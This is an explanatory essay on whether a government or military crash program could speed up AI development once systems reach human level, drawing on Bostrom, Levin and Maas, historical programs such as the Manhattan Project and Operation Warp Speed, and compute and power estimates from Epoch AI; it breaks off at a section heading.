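# Could a government military program speed up AI once it reaches human level?

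## The claim and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do mental work, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. Private companies develop the strongest systems today. Some writers expect this to change once a system matches human abilities. They think a state, most likely through its military, would then consider AI worth almost any price and fund faster development than any company could afford.

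The claim is that once somebody builds an AI that performs at human level, a state could move it onto far more hardware and assign it engineers and teachers who work in shifts, day and night, and that the AI would then pass the best human experts much sooner than it would have otherwise. The main difficulty is knowing how quickly the AI would have improved without the state. Companies also buy hardware, hire engineers and pay people to correct their models, so quick progress after human level would not by itself show that a government had sped anything up.

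### Early versions

James Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots", a blog post of November 2008, comes close to the claim. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a record of their debate about how fast machines might improve themselves. Miller's "bots" are whole-brain emulations, software copies of human brains. In the scenario, a group with $300 million rents computers at off-peak hours, which gives it roughly $3 billion of hardware for the thousand hours it needs. The resulting bot might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. But hardware keeps getting cheaper, so everyone now expects cheap bots within a lifetime, and governments put trillions into "bot Manhattan Projects", with the American and Chinese militaries racing each other.

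Miller's scenario includes the state, the military and the surge of money after a first success. It leaves out the teachers. It also leaves out the leap past human ability, since Miller's governments spend their trillions on making a human-equivalent mind affordable. Hanson immediately objected that Miller had assumed a total war, and that there need not be a race to win.

The idea of an AI pupil comes from a separate proposal. In *What would it take to move rapidly*, Ben Goertzel (2010) proposed building an "AGI toddler" and then teaching it, as a childlike step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people on nearly all cognitive tasks. He asked whether the work needed an "AGI Manhattan Project" and answered that 33 people and about $25 million over five years would be enough. He lacked an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration striking enough to persuade funders.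 His plan was private and didn't involve the military, but it shares with Miller's the idea that one visible success would bring in the funding.

More recently, Leopold Aschenbrenner has used the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, as a model for a national AI effort. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* objects that most military technologies belong in a different class. A reader's comment on it describes the hard part of Aschenbrenner's version as making the chips and building a cluster of them for about $100 billion. The main emphasis has thus moved from teaching the AI to building its hardware.

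### Training, compute and copies

A present-day AI system is a model, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting those parameters using data or feedback. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and the training procedure adjusts it according to how well it did.

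All this takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. Engineers measure the total work of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* works through an example from a draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then simulating the thirty years from birth to adulthood, about 10⁹ seconds, takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the simulation ran ten times faster, those thirty years of experience would take three years.

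In this example, extra hardware leads directly to an earlier date, as the claim requires. However, Cotra gave this way of estimating only 5% weight in her forecast, and no step in the example has to wait for anything in the outside world.

Copying matters as much as training, because once a developer has the parameters, any number of machines can run them. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* assumes that a human-level AI would take about 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. On those figures, training takes as much computation as running a single copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. A cluster fast enough to finish training in one year could then run about 300 million copies at once. Both figures are older assumptions, not measurements, and the calculation ignores limits on memory and communication. But even if the result were a thousand times too high, the cluster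 could still run 300,000 copies.

In the AI-Foom debate, Carl Shulman pointed out that whoever holds a cost-effective AI design can turn money into research by renting hardware and running copies on it, instead of hiring people. A state could do this on a large scale, but so could the company that trained the model, using the machines it already had. The state would contribute only the hardware it added to those machines.

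### Three meanings of "human level"

Writers use "human level" to mean that AI matches people at one kind of task, at AI research, or at nearly all tasks, and the claim changes depending on which they mean.

If "human level" means matching people at one kind of task, AI has already reached it in some fields. By late 2026, AI systems built by private companies had proved mathematical conjectures that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Under this definition, the claim is only that a state could have reached human level faster in those fields, or could reach it in some field where machines still lag.

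If "human level" means human level at AI research, the claim is about feedback, because a system that can design and test its successors adds to the effort that improves it. State hardware would run more copies of that system. It could do this research without human-level physical skills.

If "human level" means AGI, an AI at least as capable as people at nearly all tasks, it is unclear why the program would need human teachers. Such an AI would be at least as capable a teacher, and many copies of it could work through the night. The human shifts would start just as most of their work became replaceable, unless they supplied something the AI could not get in another way. Military writers sometimes use a narrower standard. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute describes systems that could do anything a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection, and suggests that they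 could cut the tempo of military innovation from decades to weeks. That claim is about AI speeding up the military, and it could be true even if the military did nothing to speed up AI.

The laptop matters because machines are weakest at manual work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practiced every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

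Good judgment in text also does not carry over safely to controlling a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models behaved well nearly every time in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.

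This pattern is called Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the usual explanation, which is that evolution made people very good at things like running, so machines designed by humans struggle to match them. Evolution never prepared people to multiply large numbers, so even a crude calculator does it better.

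But the gap is closing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks on which the best system succeeds at least four times in five rose from 17% to 25% over one year, then reached 43% three months later. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% success over 16 tasks on a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 valid attempts.

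AI reaches human level at different skills at different times, so there is no single day on which a government program could begin. By the time a system matches people at what they do best, it will be far better than them at other things. If a government waited until AI could load a dishwasher as well as a person, the system it took over would already be superhuman at mathematics. A program set to begin when AI reached human level at mathematics would already have started.

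### Bostrom's equation

The best-known reason to expect a surge of effort near human level comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, summarizes the argument. Bostrom puts it as an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise after AI reaches human level, because the new abilities will attract interest and investment. He also thinks recalcitrance may be low for hardware, since a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more of it. In his account, the system later reaches a "crossover", after which most of the improvement is its own work. Bostrom concludes that a machine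 would probably go from human level to far beyond it within minutes to years, though he does not exclude decades. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel also expected years rather than decades.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote the equation out in a form that shows where a government would enter. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, α*I* its own contribution to its improvement, β the contribution of outsiders and *k* a constant recalcitrance. Then

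d*I*/d*t* = (α*I* + β) / *k*

A crash program, meaning a project with exceptional money, staff and priority, raises β. How much time this saves depends heavily on α. Suppose, for illustration, that *k* and β are both 1, that time is measured in years, and that intelligence must rise from 1 to 10. If the AI contributes nothing to its own improvement, the rise takes nine years, and doubling the outside effort cuts it to four and a half. If α is also 1, so that the AI starts out contributing as much as the outsiders do, the rise takes about 20 months, and doubling the outside effort cuts it only to about 17. Extra hardware also runs more copies of the AI, so it raises α as well as β. Doubling both cuts the 20 months to about ten.

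Benthall was interested in recalcitrance. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy improvements are made first, growth approaches a steady rate instead of exploding. β then has no effect on the long-run rate, and outside effort matters mainly at the beginning.

### Two objections

One objection is that interest will rise near human level but may not rise enough. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion pointed out that effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. The easy gains may also be gone by then. A commenter asked why an AI able to read at great speed would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Pretraining has since made that a fair description of how developers work, with the reading and much of the hardware coming first.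 One reply was that ability might jump suddenly, so that resources the weaker system could not use would still be available. That is possible, but the jump would need an explanation.

The guide also compares funding for renewable energy with measures of technical progress. Funding in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose steeply after the oil crisis of 1979, but the measures responded surprisingly little, and some kept to nearly the same trend throughout the boom. This is one case, and the guide does not pursue it, but it is a useful warning against assuming that more funding means faster progress. A claim about governments in particular must also account for private investment, because the same prospect attracts both investors and defense ministries. Part of Bostrom's surge would therefore come without any state program.

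The other objection, which Benthall raises, is that Bostrom gives no measurable definition of intelligence, the quantity on the left side of the equation. Bostrom gives no units for effort or recalcitrance either. Without these, nobody can say what it would mean for intelligence to grow twice as fast, or check whether it had. The philosopher David Chalmers had already answered a similar complaint, and Goertzel repeats his answer with approval. Chalmers argued that "intelligence" may be a grab-bag of different abilities, so long as some of the important ones keep improving as technology does. This seems right as a defense of the general direction, but it does not help estimate how many months a government could gain.

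### Time saved

A speedup can be measured in months without settling what intelligence is. For a given capability, such as doing the work of a leading AI research team, the time saved is the difference between two estimated dates: when private developers would have reached it on their own, and when they or the state would reach it with a government program in place. If companies would have needed 36 months and the program takes 24, it has saved a year, regardless of how good the system is in other respects.

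Both times are measured from the day the government decides to act, so months spent on hiring, construction and security clearances count against the program, as does any delay it causes by drawing chips and researchers away from companies. The estimate for private companies must also allow for their own acceleration. In robot control, for example, a program launched to raise the 19.6% success rate on those 16 tasks would have had two months before a commercial model doubled it. If the program had taken longer than that to reach the same score, it would have saved no time, and if it had also slowed the company down, it would have delayed the result.

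## When extra resources speed up a project

Extra funding speeds up some projects by years and others barely at all. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked which kind of project AGI is. Levin and Maas, whose backgrounds are in politics and international law, wanted outsiders to be able to tell when a state could gain years by launching a crash program.

### Surface area and the runway

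Their answer depends on what they call surface area, meaning how far a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few people having ideas, often one after another, and hiring more people does not bring the ideas sooner. When it is large, researchers have already listed the sub-problems and can give each one to a different team.

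Levin and Maas illustrate this with the atomic bomb. If the United States had spent 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew that building one would involve enriching uranium or designing explosive charges to compress the core, so nobody could have said where the money should go. By 1942 physicists had a list of such tasks.

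A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a project would take ten years on its present budget. Of those, *s* years are serial time, taken by steps that must follow one another, and the rest is work that divides perfectly among extra people and machines. Multiplying the resources by *r* then brings the total to

*s* + (10 − *s*) / *r*

Ten times the resources would finish the project in 1.9 years if *s* is one year, but in 8.2 years if *s* is eight. Levin and Maas give no formula. Real work never divides perfectly, so the extra resources would save less time than this calculation gives.

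Levin and Maas called the period when a crash program could succeed a runway. During this period, the main theory is complete and engineers can solve the remaining problems within a few years, given enough money. They based the scale of such a program on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program, each of which took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. In 2020, that share was about $80 billion a year. By comparison, the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build. The program would have ten to a hundred times the resources of existing AI projects, which they thought was more than private companies could afford. It might shorten more than a decade of work to three and a half years, as long as the Manhattan Project took, or at most eight, as long as Apollo took.

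Levin and Maas thought AI was most likely still approaching the runway in 2020, with basic research left to do and perhaps some elements of human thought undiscovered. But they allowed that the field might already be on the runway. In that case, enlarging models like GPT-3, the text model that OpenAI released that year, would eventually produce AGI, and a state could get there well before OpenAI by spending more. They also allowed that there might never be a runway. One unexpected discovery might turn existing machines into AGI almost at once, and until then nobody would know what to spend the money on. They thought this would be surprising, because comparable projects had all needed large-scale engineering.

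### Four crash programs

The Manhattan Project fits the argument well, which is expected because Levin and Maas based the argument partly on it. Martinez and Byrne date the government's first official step, an advisory committee, to October 1939. The later dates and costs are from Stine's 2009 study for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. President Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December, and the Army tested one in July 1945. The project was originally estimated at $148 million but had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars.

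Much of the money paid for work done in parallel. The managers did not know which of two bomb fuels they could make in quantity, so they built plants for both, uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford, while a laboratory at Los Alamos designed the weapon. This avoided the years they might have lost by trying the wrong fuel first. They still had to finish the plants and run them long enough to collect the material, and no number of extra physicists at Los Alamos could have eliminated that wait.

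Apollo took longer. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person into space, and astronauts landed on the moon in July 1969. Stine puts the cost from 1960 to 1973 at $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Separate teams worked on the Saturn V rocket, the command and service modules and the lunar module at the same time, but NASA could be sure the parts worked together only after flying them. Apollo 8 circled the moon, Apollo 9 tested the lunar module in Earth orbit and Apollo 10 rehearsed the descent before Apollo 11 landed. A larger budget could have bought more rockets, but Apollo 11 would still have had to wait for the results of Apollo 10.

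Of the four projects, the Strategic Computing Initiative is the only one that failed and the only one that aimed at machine intelligence. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran it from 1983 to 1993 and spent just over $1 billion. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe a plan shaped like a pyramid. Better chips would go into faster computers, which would run the AI software for an autonomous land vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a battle management system. DARPA meant to develop every layer at once.

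Software was the weak layer. DARPA was counting on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, existing systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, and DARPA wanted 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. The faster hardware arrived, but nobody found a workable way to write and organize rules on that scale. Computer vision also fell short, and DARPA canceled the land vehicle. But speech recognition met its goals, and a planning program called DART helped with logistics in the 1991 Gulf War.

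Roland and Shiman's explanation of how DARPA's program differed from Apollo anticipates the idea of surface area. NASA had its components in hand or within reach, so managers could plan how to connect them, whereas DARPA was trying to connect components that nobody had yet invented. Levin and Maas count DARPA's program as a case of a state wrongly believing that it was on the runway.

However, DARPA's program is a weak test of what money can do. DARPA spent about $100 million a year, less than a hundredth of 0.4% of American GDP at the time. A program a hundred times larger might have explored other approaches, including some that later worked. Still, the review suggests that AI in those years lacked the methods to use more computing power, and a bigger budget for expert systems would have run into the same problem.

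Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, shows what a government can do when private companies are already at work. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes it in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The government announced the program on May 15, 2020, and had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of the year. The first Americans were vaccinated on December 14. The program backed six vaccines using three technologies, much as the managers of the atomic bomb project had backed two fuels. Every company that reached large final trials began them before its first small trials had ended. Companies also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. One company completed a review of trial data in three weeks instead of the usual six months.

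Some steps did not speed up. Trials of both vaccines that regulators authorized in December 2020 required two doses three or four weeks apart, then about two months of monitoring for side effects. Manufacturers waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that had previously shipped within a week. By the end of January 2021, they had released 63.7 million doses, against a goal of 300 million.

The program was only part of the reason the first Covid vaccines arrived so quickly, though it often gets all the credit. Their clinical development took seven months, while the fastest vaccine before the pandemic had taken four years to get from the laboratory to the public, according to *Lessons for the HIV response from structural innovations catalysed by COVID-19*. But Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on March 16, two months before the program existed and 63 days after scientists had settled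 the vaccine's design, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Earlier work on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, had shown them which protein to target. Pfizer, which won the first American authorization, took an advance order from the program but no money for development.

Health Policy Watch's *U.S. Government Invested $31.9 Billion in mRNA Vaccine Research and Procurement* reports that 92% of American public spending on mRNA Covid vaccines bought doses and 7% paid for trials. The government had put at least $337 million into the underlying research over several decades before the pandemic. The crash program therefore helped mostly late in the process, by taking on the financial risk of building production lines for vaccines that might fail. That probably brought mass vaccination forward by months, but it did much less to speed up the invention of the vaccines.

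### The signals of 2020 and the situation in 2026

Levin and Maas could not measure surface area directly, so they looked at how people with money and inside knowledge behaved. In 2020 that behavior was evidence against a runway. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. No AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development and could have afforded it. OpenAI, the lab most committed to enlarging its models, avoided strong public claims that this would lead to AGI. Nobody credible was suggesting that the US or Chinese government had secretly begun a sprint.

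Most of these signs have since reversed. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would spend about $80 billion in one fiscal year on data centers for AI, the same sum that Levin and Maas proposed for a national program. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Officials have changed their language too, though that doesn't mean a government program exists. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a commission advising Congress on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".

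By Levin and Maas's reasoning, a lab that suddenly attracts far more money has probably found productive ways to use it, which would mean that the surface area has grown. Such funding is good evidence of what investors believe but weaker evidence that they are right, since funders can be confident and wrong, as DARPA was in 1983. Investors may also be paying for products that sell today, without having a firm view about AGI. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze 2026) describes a boom that runs on junk bonds and improvised financial engineering, so careful technical judgment probably doesn't guide every investment.

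Levin and Maas also proposed less subjective measures. One is whether researchers can predict how performance grows with resources, which they partly can. Developers can use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, to estimate roughly how much the error will fall if they train a larger model, but not whether that model will be able to run a research project. Another measure is how much of the work needs capital and how much needs rare talent. Spending on the scale of Microsoft's shows how far AI has moved towards needing capital. The hardest measure to satisfy is still an agreed list of sub-problems which, once solved, would add up to AGI. The bomb's designers had something close to such a list by 1942. AI companies don't have one, although they have a method that keeps producing better systems.

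### If companies are already sprinting

If the companies are already on the runway, the stage at which a large increase in resources would speed up the work, Levin and Maas's case for a state program changes. They imagined a government with ten to a hundred times the resources of anyone else. Ten times Microsoft's $80 billion a year would be $800 billion, close to the whole American defense budget. A program on the scale of Apollo, at 0.4% of GDP, would be comparable to the AI spending of one large company.

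The earlier formula shows how this affects the time saved. The favorable project has one year of serial time and nine years of work that divides perfectly. If nobody has yet increased the budget, a government that doubles it cuts the project from ten years to five and a half. If companies have already multiplied the budget by ten, the project takes 1.9 years, and a government that doubles the larger budget cuts that to 1.45. The government then spends ten times as much as in the first case and saves about five months instead of four and a half years.

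AI companies use many of their machines to serve customers. A state could order them to use those machines for research instead, which would add to the effort without buying more chips. A state can also provide help that companies can't buy. During Operation Warp Speed, officials gave 18 vaccine supply contracts legal priority over other orders, sped up visas for foreign technicians and had Army engineers oversee construction at vaccine plants. If waits for equipment or permits are holding AI companies back, that kind of help could matter more than another $80 billion.

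A government might begin a program even if it expected little from it. Levin and Maas describe how a state that believes a sprint could succeed has to assume that its rivals believe so too, and may start first as a precaution, before anyone has shown that the problem is ready for one. The launch of a national program would therefore be poor evidence that it would save time.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

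Critics have attacked the comparison with the Manhattan Project on many grounds. Three of their objections bear on speed.

AI lacks the clear goal that the atomic bomb project had. A test could settle whether the bomb worked, but people still disagree about what AGI is, and "far beyond human level" has no endpoint. Stine's study supports this objection somewhat, because it includes a well-funded program without a clear goal. Between 1975 and 1980, the American government spent about $7 billion a year, in 2008 dollars, on energy technology, the same as Apollo's yearly average. But officials wanted diverse energy sources, commercial success and environmental protection all at once, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Observers generally judge the effort less successful than Apollo.

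The usual reply is to choose a narrower target. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye adopts a forecasting workshop's target of an AI researcher that compresses ten years of progress into one. A team could check, at least roughly, whether it had built such a system. AI companies have also advanced quickly without agreeing on what AGI means, by aiming at one measurable ability after another. So a vague final goal need not prevent a state from speeding up AI progress, though it makes knowing when to stop funding the program harder.

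The commercial objection is harder to answer. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* point out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each served a single customer, the government, and did not depend on wide adoption. No company was going to build an atomic bomb on its own in 1945, so the state deserves credit for almost all of the time saved. Private profit, by contrast, drives AI development. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, and implies that stopping AI development now would.

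Levin and Maas had partly anticipated this. They wrote that a sprint could consist of secret support for private companies and need not copy the wartime laboratories, because the essential similarities were the money and the urgency. Laye makes a similar case for copying Operation Warp Speed, and reports that the workshop's forecasters and policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, because the talent is in private labs. But vaccine makers had reason to hesitate without guaranteed sales, which the government provided by promising to buy doses. AI companies are already building data centers years ahead of the income that would pay for them. Laye is certain that good coordination would produce the automated researcher within a year, but doesn't estimate how long the companies would need without it.

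The remaining objection is that people choose the examples after they know how things turned out. Levin and Maas argue that AGI can probably be achieved through large-scale engineering, and they cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, all of which reached their goals. A list of every large program a government had believed in would also include Strategic Computing and the energy programs of the 1970s.

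Levin and Maas reply that even if states attempt ten sprints and nine are premature, the tenth would still make the possibility worth taking seriously. This justifies preparing for a successful sprint, but not expecting any given program to work. If one sprint in ten succeeds and saves five years, a government starting one should expect to gain six months on average, minus any delay the nine failures cause by tying up researchers and machines. Failed programs do leave useful things behind. *ARPA and SCI* traces today's driverless cars back to the slow, easily confused vehicles that DARPA funded in the 1980s, but driverless cars took about thirty years to arrive, and private companies did much of the later work.

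## How much computing power a state could add

Any crash program would buy hardware, which is the part that outsiders can estimate best. The fullest estimate is *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI. Berg and Ho imagined that the US government pooled the private sector's AI hardware and spent as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assumed that money and political support would be available and looked mainly at physical limits. They concluded that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run known at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, and about 10,000 times the run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

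### The arithmetic

Berg and Ho start from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. This is 0.8% of American GDP, the share that went to NASA at the peak of Apollo. (The 0.4% that Levin and Maas used counts Apollo alone.) They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware. They base the price of computing on Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 that gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar. They expect that figure to improve by 30% a year, so three years of purchases buy as much computing power as 3.99 years (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) would at the starting price.

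The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assume 40% utilization, meaning that the chips do 40% of the arithmetic they could do in theory. They then double the result because chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers behind the price figure. Altogether:

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

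This is closer to 6,000 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP than to 10,000 times. To finish by the end of 2027, the run would have to begin in September, before all the machines funded by the third year's money were working.

Berg and Ho also estimated the figure from the number of chips. They projected Nvidia's sales, took the American share and allowed for aging chips, which gave about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. One H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the peak speed of one H100. They estimated that a 100-day run on all of this hardware would use 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the same 40% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic as before, the run would use about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which matches their headline figure.

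The two calculations agree fairly well, but the budget calculation has the government buying the chips, while the chip calculation has it gathering into one project the 27 million chips that American companies were on course to buy anyway. Most of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore exist without the state, divided among companies and used for other things.

### Electricity

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's average of 5.7 GW. They assumed that a server with eight H100s uses 10,200 watts, that cooling and other overheads add 10%, and that chips become 40% more energy-efficient every year. Oddly, they also list the 0.4 utilization factor.

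With H100 servers alone, the fleet would draw about 38 GW. For better chips alone to cut that to 7.4 GW, the average chip would have to be five times as efficient as an H100, which would take nearly five years at 40% a year. If Berg and Ho also multiplied by 0.4 for utilization, the average chip would need to be only twice as efficient, which is much more plausible for a fleet bought mostly between 2025 and 2027, so they almost certainly did. But a chip that is waiting for data still draws much of its power, and engineers have to size the supply for the peak. Without the utilization factor, the project would need about 18.5 GW.

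Later figures support the higher number. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of data centers, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 30 GW, or 15 GW if the average chip became twice as efficient. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed for the world's 15 million at more than 10 GW, so 27 million would need at least 18 GW. That may be too low, because the 10 GW figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which counts only the chips' rated power, and a data center typically draws about twice as much.

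The correction weakens Berg and Ho's claim that electricity would not hold the project back. They noted that American companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation in 2027. That is enough to supply 7.4 GW, but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also suggested taking power from plants near two large sites under development, at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania. By their figures, this would use about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 GW, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%.

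The difficulty is building the larger amount of generation and connecting it in time, not paying for it, since it would cost about $20 billion at Berg and Ho's prices. A state could avoid part of the problem by spreading the run over several sites. Berg and Ho deliberately chose a single site because it is the hardest case for power. Companies are also planning on this scale. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that in September 2026 the chip designer Broadcom described a financing partnership for more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

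### From compute to months

How much time extra compute saves depends on how fast the companies' compute is growing anyway. Suppose the largest private project grows by a factor of *g* every year, and a state multiplies its compute by *m* all at once. The company would have reached the same size after *t* years, where *gᵗ* = *m*. So

time saved = log *m* / log *g*

Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the companies' chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. If companies' compute grows fourfold a year, the project would reach a given amount of compute 12 to 14 months earlier. A tenfold increase would save 1.7 years and a hundredfold increase only 3.3, because each additional year of lead requires multiplying the project's compute by four again. These figures don't measure what anyone would achieve with the compute.

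Berg and Ho say the project they describe would be about two years ahead of schedule. Grok 3 appeared in February 2025 after a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year from there, companies would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the summer of 2029, so the project's run at the end of 2027 would be about 20 months early. But Epoch AI now estimates that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year, with a range from fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, companies would reach that size by the end of 2028, and the project would save only a year.

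Total computing power is also a safer way to compare projects than the size of their largest training runs, which leaves out the computing used for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments rather than the final training runs for its models. A state could get far ahead on the size of a single run by halting all its experiments, but a company could do the same and has reasons not to.

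Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has since given more careful estimates of those fleets. Its medians for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's AI lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Together they had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. Pooling them would have saved about 11 months at fourfold annual growth. The estimates are uncertain, especially for DeepMind, which might have had anywhere from one million to 2.5 million.

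A government could go further and take chips that the leading labs don't use. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. At that share, the United States would have about 11.5 million H100-equivalents, or 6.6 times OpenAI's fleet, and taking them all would give a lead of about 16 months. Much of this hardware was running advertising systems, cloud services and smaller companies' models, all of which would have to stop.

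In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving its products. If a state used all five fleets for research, it would have about seven times OpenAI's research compute, but it would also end services that a billion people use and the income that pays for new data centers.

These are upper limits, because the formula assumes that pooling takes no time. The fleets contain different kinds of chips in many places, and software written for Google's chips does not run unchanged on Nvidia's. If combining them took six months, an 11-month lead would shrink to five months, because the companies would have kept growing during that time anyway.

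### Company spending in 2026

Private spending has risen far beyond Berg and Ho's budget since they published in July 2025. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made more than $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to spend $720–740 billion for the year. At the third-quarter rate, they would spend Berg and Ho's $244 billion in three and a half months. Some of this money isn't spent on AI, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, compared with 0.8% for NASA at its peak.

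The stock of chips is also ahead of Berg and Ho's projection. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year, and annual sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026, and America's share would be about 38 million. Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips, which make up about two-thirds of the total. America would have about 25 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia by then, a year before they expected it to have 27 million. A state could therefore attempt its enormous run sooner than they thought, but it would not save more time by doing so, because the companies have grown too.

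The computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to complete more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size every month by the end of 2027. In 100 days, using 8-bit arithmetic, the site could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The national run would be six or seven times larger, about 16 months ahead of what one company could do at one site.

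Nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their biggest training runs now are. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, from the summer of 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch has had little data on closed models since early 2025. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the record would reach roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026.

### New chips or higher prices

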